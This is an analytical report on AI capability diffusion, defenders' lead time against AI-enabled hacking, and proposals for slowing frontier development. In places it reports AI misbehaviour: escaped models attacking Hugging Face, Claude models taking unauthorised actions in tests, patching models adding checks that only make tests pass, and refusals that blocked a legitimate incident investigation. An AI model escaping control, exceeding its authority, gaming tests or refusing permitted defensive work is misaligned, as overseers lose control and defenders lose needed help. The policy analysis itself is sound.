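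According to Mozilla, Washington decided against a ban and has put pressure on the companies instead. By late October, China's Commerce Ministry was protesting American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, as Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported.

A ban would have done little to prevent misuse. It wouldn't have stopped a gang in Eastern Europe from downloading GLM-5.3 to attack an American hospital, and people planning a serious crime inside the United States would have been unlikely to obey it either. The hospital's security staff probably would have obeyed it and lost a tool whose previous version, GLM-5.2, helped Hugging Face investigate its own break-in. A ban could still have served other purposes, such as keeping American companies from depending on Chinese suppliers or running models that might contain hidden faults.

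Enforcement would be difficult even at home. Officials would have to decide whether a model that Singapore's national programme built on Qwen counts as Chinese, and do the same for the rest of Qwen's more than 100,000 variants.

A ban might reduce misuse abroad indirectly, by closing the American market to foreign developers and so giving them less reason to publish. Z.AI publishes partly to reach American customers, and Moonshot and Alibaba want a share of what hosting companies earn. But these companies would still want customers elsewhere, and Beijing would still want influence in developing countries. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) argues that if China restricts its models, the United States should spread its own more widely to win those users. If Washington followed that advice, Beijing's restrictions would do much less to keep dangerous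 capabilities from the public.

### What would stop foreign publication

If Chinese developers suddenly stop publishing model weights, the most likely cause is an order from the Chinese government. Webster has no doubt that the government could enforce one. It might issue the order after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese systems, or after a disaster abroad that other countries blamed on China. An agreement with the United States is also conceivable. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne, but neither arrangement commits anyone to withholding weights.

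Commercial motives would probably take effect more slowly, and one company deciding not to publish would achieve little. If four companies could publish equivalent models after four, five, six and seven months, persuading the fastest not to publish would delay the first release by one month.

Even a complete halt in China would not keep capabilities closed indefinitely. Raschka's December estimates suggest it would increase the lag in general ability from roughly three months to six. The lag might grow further, because American open-weight developers could no longer learn from new Chinese models. After that, the lag would depend mostly on companies such as Amazon and Meta, which are subject to American law, and on Mistral, which American law can't easily control.

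A single closed developer has little influence over whether foreign developers catch up and publish. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's weights private, but Z.AI published a model with similar abilities less than five months later. Announcing Mythos may even have spurred competitors. AsiaOne reports that the model's hacking skills worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions, and Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access. To avoid spurring competitors, a developer could say less about what its model can do, but defenders would then get less warning.

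Anthropic's restraint did determine what people could download in the meantime. If it had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, criminals would have had them at once, and Chinese companies could have built their next models on top of them. Beijing would also have lost the advantage Webster describes, which is the chance to learn from American mistakes and block a Chinese release before the dangerous capability is public.

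## What defenders do with the time before capabilities spread

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview gave defenders roughly five to seven months before anyone could download a comparable model. In that time, they found software flaws much faster than they could fix them. Finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix typically takes about five months, so a lag of four to seven months protects some systems but ends too soon to protect many others. Most defences against biological weapons take longer, and few gain much from a delay of this length.

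### Who got Mythos Preview, and for how long

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Outside the company, Willison (2026) supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

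On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the new members work in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need tools this capable.

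The public got Fable 5 about a week later, so Anthropic kept Mythos's abilities from ordinary customers for only nine weeks. After that, it used safeguards to limit what customers could do instead of withholding the model. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the September release of Fable 5.1 declines high-risk hacking requests or passes them to an Opus model, while Mythos 5.1, released the same month, answers more of them for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals and created three levels of access.

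OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which applies different guardrails to approved security professionals than to ordinary users. In June it announced Project Daybreak, in which it works with partners to find and fix flaws.

Two open-weight releases at least partly ended defenders' head start. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August, was close to Mythos Preview at exploiting known flaws, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, did about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks. The table shows how long each group of defenders had before those dates.

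| Group | Access began | Weeks before GLM-5.3 | Weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 or so Glasswing partners | 7 April | 20 | 30 |
| About 150 further organisations | 2 June | 12 | 22 |
| The public, with guardrails | Early June | 11 | 21 |

The water and power companies had the most to repair and joined eight weeks after the technology companies. In June, Anthropic told them to expect many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. That same week, Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported a shorter estimate from Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, who thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. Counted from April, his estimate gave a range of September to November, which was about right. A water company that planned for even the earliest date in Anthropic's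 range would have been ready about a month after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in the first month. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

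The partners mostly repair their own products without publishing details, so outsiders can't count their fixes. They can count what happened to the flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software, because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
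| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed, by Anthropic's count | 629 |

The maintainers had therefore fixed about 12 per cent of what Anthropic had reported to them. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, arrived at a much lower figure of about 4 per cent using Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

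Cornelißen (2026) compares the two counts in *Glasswing* and explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, even if they never answered the report. The higher figure is probably the better measure of how much safer the software has become. VulnCheck sells data about flaws and advertises its products at the end of its critique, but Anthropic has just as much reason to want Glasswing to look successful. Many of the reports are also recent, and some maintainers will not have got to them yet.

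Even so, 12 per cent after seven months is low, and the share of flaws fixed was no higher than at the start. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14 per cent. Anthropic said then that it expected many more fixes soon, because it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public.

One criticism in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) seems to rest on a misreading. It treats more than 1,600 entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses that label for a flaw that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates suggest careless counting and are little evidence of whether anyone else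 has found the flaws.

The complaint about overworked maintainers is better founded. Much open-source software depends on a few volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. Outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the reports that maintainers received. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without that check, often because maintainers had asked to see every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 that curl assessed or published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still undecided. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only in public, where attackers can read them too.

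Claude's severity ratings add to maintainers' work. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent of the same findings. A volunteer who trusts Claude's ratings therefore has almost no way to decide what to fix first.

### Which flaws attackers use

Large companies with paid staff have fixed far more. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that on 13 October Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in Windows and its other products. It had fixed nearly 1,000 in September, which was already about ten times the normal monthly number. In all of 2020, its previous record year, it fixed 1,261. Microsoft credits language models for the increase. The company belongs to Glasswing but also has access to other models, so outsiders can't tell how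 many of the flaws it would have fixed without Mythos.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. By mid-October, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 in 2026, while only 26 flaws in Microsoft products had been added to the US government's list of known exploited flaws that year. Even if all 26 were among those fixed, that is less than 1 per cent. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, by Microsoft researchers Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), also concludes that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws.

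VulnCheck takes the two in 442 as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The figure could equally mean that Glasswing worked, since maintainers often had a fix ready before the flaw became public and most attackers had no model that could exploit it. A better test will come in 2027, when attackers will have had Kimi K3.1 Pro for several months and many of the reported flaws will probably still be unfixed.

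Because only a small share of flaws are exploited, defenders can get most of the benefit without fixing everything. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra advises companies to install the fixes for the 26 exploited flaws first. This is sensible for a small security team, but a flaw gets onto the list only after somebody has used it in an attack. The list would also become a poorer guide if a cheap model could turn almost any flaw into a working attack, because attackers could then use flaws that they now ignore.

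### Finding, fixing and installing

A hospital is protected from a software flaw only after someone finds the flaw, the software's maker writes a fix, and the hospital installs it. Mythos Preview made the first step fast. Glasswing's partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in a month. Language models now find over 85 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, compared with under 20 per cent at the start of 2025.

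Someone then has to check that each finding is real, which has become the slowest part of the process for open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people reviewed about 6,000 findings in the six months to October. At 1,000 a month, the findings that nobody had reviewed or reported by November would take more than two years to work through, even if Claude found nothing else. In response, Anthropic offers a free scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own code and check the results themselves. This moves the checking to the people who know the code best, but they have also complained of having too much to do.

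Fixes for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found by May took two weeks on average to write. Most reported flaws had no fix yet, so the average probably reflects the easier cases. The 90-day convention gives a more cautious figure.

Installing fixes takes the longest. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to deal with a flaw that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Companies often test each fix first in case it breaks other software, so 1,400 fixes in a month means far more testing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, adds that the US government's main database of flaws has a backlog, which makes tools that rely on it less reliable for deciding which flaws are urgent.

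If finding a flaw takes 30 days, fixing it takes 14 and installing the fix takes 107, the total is 151 days, or five months. If the fix takes the full 90 days, the total is seven and a half months. In both cases, half of the systems still lack the fix at the end, because 107 days is the median time to install it.

A simple model shows what a particular lag would achieve. Suppose organisations install a fix at a steady rate, so that half of those still unprotected install it every 107 days. The share protected *t* days after the fix appears is then

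1 − 2^(−t/107)

A four-month lag gives defenders about 122 days. Finding the flaw and fixing it quickly takes 44 days, which leaves 78 to install the fix. In that time, 40 per cent of systems get it. The table shows the results for the other cases.

| Lag before an open-weight model catches up | Systems protected if the fix takes 14 days | Systems protected if the fix takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
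| Four months | 40 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Seven months | 67 per cent | 45 per cent |

These results are rough because they leave out the wait for findings to be checked, and because Moody's used data from February 2026, before Mythos, so installation may have sped up or slowed down since. But they suggest that there is no sharp cutoff between a useful delay and a futile one. When fixes are quick, each extra month of lag between the fourth and the seventh protects about another 9 per cent of systems. Cutting the time for a fix from 90 days to 14 achieves about as much as lengthening the lag by two and a half months, and a software company can make that change without anyone else's agreement.

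The average also covers large differences in how quickly fixes get installed. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so Mozilla's 271 fixes probably reached most users within weeks, well within the four months. Four months is far too short for a water company that may have to shut down a pump to update its controller, and some old equipment will never get a fix.

Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. In the third quarter of 2026, the security firm Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation began within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Most organisations take months to install a fix, so attackers who want to use a flaw can usually do so first. Keeping models closed can't change that, but it limits how many attackers have the skill to exploit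 flaws. GLM-5.3 has already weakened this protection, as its cheap Firefox exploits showed.

So far, attackers don't seem to be making much use of AI. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 saw it in only 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked that quarter. Moody's thinks high computing costs and restricted access to the best models are holding back large-scale AI attacks, but expects both obstacles to be temporary. If Moody's is right, keeping models closed was still giving defenders some protection in the autumn, several months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

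### Repairs that need less time

If AI could write fixes as well as it finds flaws, the delay between finding a flaw and having a fix would almost disappear. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write fixes. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They worked much faster than open-source maintainers, largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

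But a count of patches doesn't show whether they work. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this for 1Password, which makes a password manager, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the guardrails for approved security professionals, to fix six complicated, high-impact flaws. They varied the instructions and the amount of help, and counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without breaking anything else. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked one way of exploiting a flaw but not others, or added a check that made the tests pass without fixing the underlying fault.

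Six hard flaws are a severe test, and models may do better on routine ones. But an incomplete patch that looks complete may be worse than no patch, because the maintainer closes the report. Mierczuk and colleagues recommend that engineers who know the code supervise the patching, which would then be limited by the same shortage of people that slows down checking.

Defenders can use the time to prove mathematically that software is free of certain flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. A computer can check these proofs line by line. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws for every input it covers, so defenders don't have to find them one at a time. It also remains valid when attackers get a better model. But it covers only the properties that somebody chose to prove, and users still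 have to install the proven version.

Defenders can also do a lot without finding new flaws. Two-step logins, stricter default settings and complete activity logs make many kinds of attack harder, whichever flaw the attacker uses. Anthropic recommends all of these, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to adopt such basics. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models, but a hospital without access to Mythos can also use that time to turn on two-step logins.

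### A defender locked out

Restrictions on models can hinder defenders, as they did after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Two escaped OpenAI models had taken more than 17,000 actions on the company's systems. To analyse those actions, staff had to give a model large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. James (2026) reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus refused the task.

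The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this let them reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords and keys that the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They also avoided sending logs that contained stolen credentials to a closed service.

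This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can harm defenders, and that downloadable models are valuable in an emergency. It is weaker evidence against holding back the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was much worse than Mythos Preview at hacking, but Hugging Face needed only a model that would read the logs. If Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April, the investigation might have gone a little faster.

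Anthropic had started a programme in May that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals, but a company needs to be approved before an attack. Hugging Face, quoted by SC Media, advises having a capable model tested and ready to run in-house before an incident. A technology company can do this fairly easily, but a small hospital probably has neither the computers nor the staff. For most defenders, advance approval from a closed developer would therefore be more practical.

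Restricting a model hurts defenders most when only a short list of organisations can use it. Glasswing covered about 200 organisations, while everyone else had to use models whose safeguards sometimes blocked legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that it's hard to make safeguards both strong and precise when the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Looser safeguards would have helped Hugging Face, but also an attacker who claimed to be investigating an intrusion.

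### Biology takes longer

In software, a defender who finds a flaw can often remove it before anyone attacks. People have no equivalent protection against a biological virus that doesn't exist yet. The lag before capabilities spread therefore has to be compared with the time it takes to build general defences, most of which take longer than a software update.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA comes closest to being a defense that fits in the time before capabilities spread. Nouri (2025) proposes in *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build* that an AI model inside the production process watch for toxin genes and unusual combinations. A seller that already screens its orders could probably add new dangerous sequences to its checks, or install better software, within a few months. With early access to a closed model, it might also learn which disguised orders get through.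 Making every seller screen is much harder because it requires laws in many countries, which usually take years, and an attacker needs only one seller that doesn't check.

Defenders can't use this time to develop a vaccine against a new virus, because that work can begin only when the virus appears. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, almost eleven months later. That was exceptionally fast and built on years of research into related viruses. An extra four months before criminals get a model would not shorten that process. Governments can use the time to order protective equipment or reserve factory space, but building new factories takes years.

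Disease monitoring gains time after an attack rather than before it. If cases double every three days, spotting an outbreak ten days earlier means about a tenth as many people are infected when it is found, which may decide whether health workers can still contain it. Testing sewage or hospital samples for unfamiliar pathogens requires laboratories, trained staff and a reliable budget. A city with a working programme could extend it before capabilities spread, but a country starting from nothing could not build one in that time.

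The length of the lag in biology is uncertain because SaferAI's estimate of a few months comes from one assessment of one model, GLM-5.2. If the estimate is about right, keeping a model closed does more to prevent biological attacks during those months than to help anyone prepare for what follows. Preparation depends much more on starting early. A government that began improving its screening and monitoring after OpenAI's 2025 warning about biological threats has had well over a year, which is several times as much time as keeping any one model closed is likely to add.

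## Whether slowing development buys time for safety research

Holding back a finished model gives people outside the company time to prepare for misuse. It does much less for researchers trying to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, because the company can still use the model internally to build a stronger one. Slowing work on the next model could give those researchers more time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But the steps Anthropic had taken by December 2026 would gain only days or weeks, and American companies probably can't gain a year or two unless China slows down too.

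### Delaying a release and delaying development

Safety research includes work on alignment (giving a model the goals its developers intend) and control (stopping a model from doing serious harm even if its goals are wrong). In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats "capability restraint" as one of three things that determine whether developers can build advanced AI safely. The other two are progress on safety and the ability to evaluate risks, and restraint gives developers more time for both. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

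Slowing development can conflict with preparing for misuse. Suppose an American company is due to finish a model with dangerous hacking skills in July, and a Chinese company is due to publish an equivalent in November. The American company slows down and finishes in September. If the Chinese company still publishes in November, defenders get two months with the closed model rather than four. If the Chinese company relies on learning from American models and so slips to January, defenders still get four months, and alignment researchers get two extra months before either model exists.

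### How far a leader can slow down

A company that is three months ahead can spend up to three months on extra safety work and still finish first. If it takes longer, a rival will reach the next capability before it does, perhaps with less care. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects.

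*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One company acting alone can therefore slow down by a few months at most before an American rival overtakes it. All the American companies acting together might manage 6 to 12 months. Amodei wants a year or two, so China would have to slow down too or the American lead would have to grow.

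Even 6 to 12 months may be an overestimate. Most of the lags testers measured in 2026 were 3 to 7 months, counting from a closed model's public release.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 people, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

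The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Someone can therefore support the statement and expect AI to advance faster in 2027 than in 2026.

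Such tools would have to include ways to check that others are keeping their promises, so that a country that slowed down could tell whether its rival had done the same. In response to the statement, the think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification methods. Governments could do this work before deciding whether they want a slowdown.

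### Why Amodei changed his mind

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause on training the most powerful models. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that this made little sense, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or hacking. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, by contrast, misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct.

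This is a good argument about alignment experiments, but a weaker one about preparations that don't require a capable model. Secure data centres and new laws take years, so an earlier start would have helped with both.

Two developments persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Then escaped OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

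Amodei would use the extra time mainly for alignment research, and also to let the public debate how society should use AI. He proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need government support, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
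3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with such evaluators. In the November sequel, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation. One is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

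### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic paused some training around the start of September, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and assigned pretraining researchers to work on safeguards and security. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its normal work. Such criteria are a better test than a fixed return date, because a team can't meet them just by waiting.

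Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary measures were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought companies had not yet used the time to put serious preventive controls in place.

In November Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run until January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and paused general releases until its filters against misuse improve. Only the training delay and the 14-day wait slow development.

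In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic could extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. A hundred people working for six weeks do about 12 person-years of work, and these people will keep working on safety after training resumes, so the transfers may do more for safety than the delay itself.

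Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slows Anthropic down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Evaluators with access to Anthropic's training schedule could answer this, which is a good reason to put them in place before companies start promising to slow down.

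### How much time these measures gain

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of very advanced AI, has modelled each measure. Lifland (2026) gives the results for two milestones in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and is as good at it as the best humans. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate nearly all white-collar work.

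| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If its staff spend the six weeks finding better training methods, the run that starts in January can make up most of the lost time.

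A wait has a larger effect because it slows the research itself, although the company can still use its previous model. Suppose research proceeds at speed *s*(old) with the previous model and *s*(new) with the new one. If the company has to wait *w* days before using the new model, and then makes up the work it missed, the time it loses is

*w* × (1 − *s*(old)/*s*(new))

A 14-day wait sets the company back by less than three days if the new model makes research 25 per cent faster, and by seven days if it doubles the speed. The company loses time this way with every new model, which helps explain why the later milestone slips further than the earlier one.

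The estimates in the table depend on generous assumptions. For the 60 to 90-day wait, Lifland assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies could keep using slightly improved ones straight away. Lifland also stresses that the figures are medians of wide distributions. If AI speeds up research less than the AI Futures Project expects, waiting will delay development less, but there will also be less acceleration to slow down.

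Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, or about four months. Their results are similar to Lifland's but provide little independent support, because they come from the AI Futures Project's model. Both sets of estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

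### Are the delays too short?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during them. If each generation doubled the speed of research, they would gain 42 days by the formula above.

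Amodei presents the 14-day wait as a small first step, and Lifland sees some value in practising the technique. Amodei also calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies only a few months apart. This is true of Anthropic's commercial position, but a delay that sets one company back can still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why the company might refuse. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if others do. Stopping would then make things worse unless it persuaded others to stop too. If a joint slowdown raised the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, Anthropic should stop only if it had at least a 57 per cent chance of bringing that slowdown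 about. But if Anthropic were only slightly safer than its rivals, with a 62 per cent chance of success instead of 80, a 6 per cent chance of persuading them would be enough. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is, which its leaders are poorly placed to judge.

Amodei believes that a careful company at the frontier pushes its competitors to adopt better safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this, but thinks that the company also pushes them to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough.

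Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Lifland thinks making the risk very low will take many years, so even a successful one-year delay would have to lead to something more lasting.

### Stronger ways to slow down

Larger delays require companies to use less computing power for capabilities research or to rely on much older models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive AI progress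 by a year. The company could use the rest to serve customers and do safety research.

In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* restricting companies to models at least nine months old when they do AI research. They also considered capping the risk each company creates, for example at a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. That cap would be loose, because 1 per cent a month adds up to more than 11 per cent over a year. It would also be hard to enforce, because assessors would have to agree on a number that nobody can measure directly.

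elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare a cap on computing power with a mandatory wait. A cap slows research at once, while a wait has more of its benefits later. They would ideally combine the two.

Governments could also slow the growth of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which the length of tasks that AI can complete grows half as fast if computing power does. If task length currently doubles every six months, AI would take two years to get from one-day tasks to 16-day tasks, or four years if computing power grew half as fast. The slowdown would provide those two extra years only if every leading developer slowed down.

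The details of a rule affect what companies do with the delay. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed period, the developer could then use that version only for safety testing, but could keep training the model. A rule that stopped training too would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. It would also let better training methods accumulate, so capabilities might jump when training resumed.

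A company can do more safety research without slowing capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that can take extra computing power for safety from either customers or capabilities research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, reduced the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 per cent at full speed to 51 per cent, and from an assumed 25 per cent to 14 per cent. The best rule that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better.

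These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. But they suggest that a company could serve fewer customers for a while and gain much of the safety benefit without falling behind its rivals. That won't work if safety research depends less on computing power than on people spending months studying how models behave. In that case, slowing development will matter more than Gan's results suggest.

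### Would a slowdown help China?

The most common objection to slowing development is that China would overtake the United States. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would lose America's competitive edge to China, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sees two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, since nobody can recall an open-weight model if something goes wrong.

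The worry about open weights applies mainly to frontier models, so regulators could restrict those and still allow releases such as Amazon's Ergo, which is months behind. The worry about superintelligence is more serious, because a slowdown that applies only to American companies gives Chinese companies time to catch up.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. This is probably true to some extent. But if Lambert and Beren are right that distillation has become less important, Chinese companies would slow down less than American ones, and the American lead would shrink.

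Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An American company that had used up its lead could therefore match its rival's speed with a fraction of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack adds that a slowdown would give companies time to protect their models and methods from spies, and that without this protection China could take much of the lead anyway.

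A careful pace might also delay development less than it appears to. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If better preparation would have prevented those setbacks, OpenAI might have progressed just as quickly at a steadier pace.

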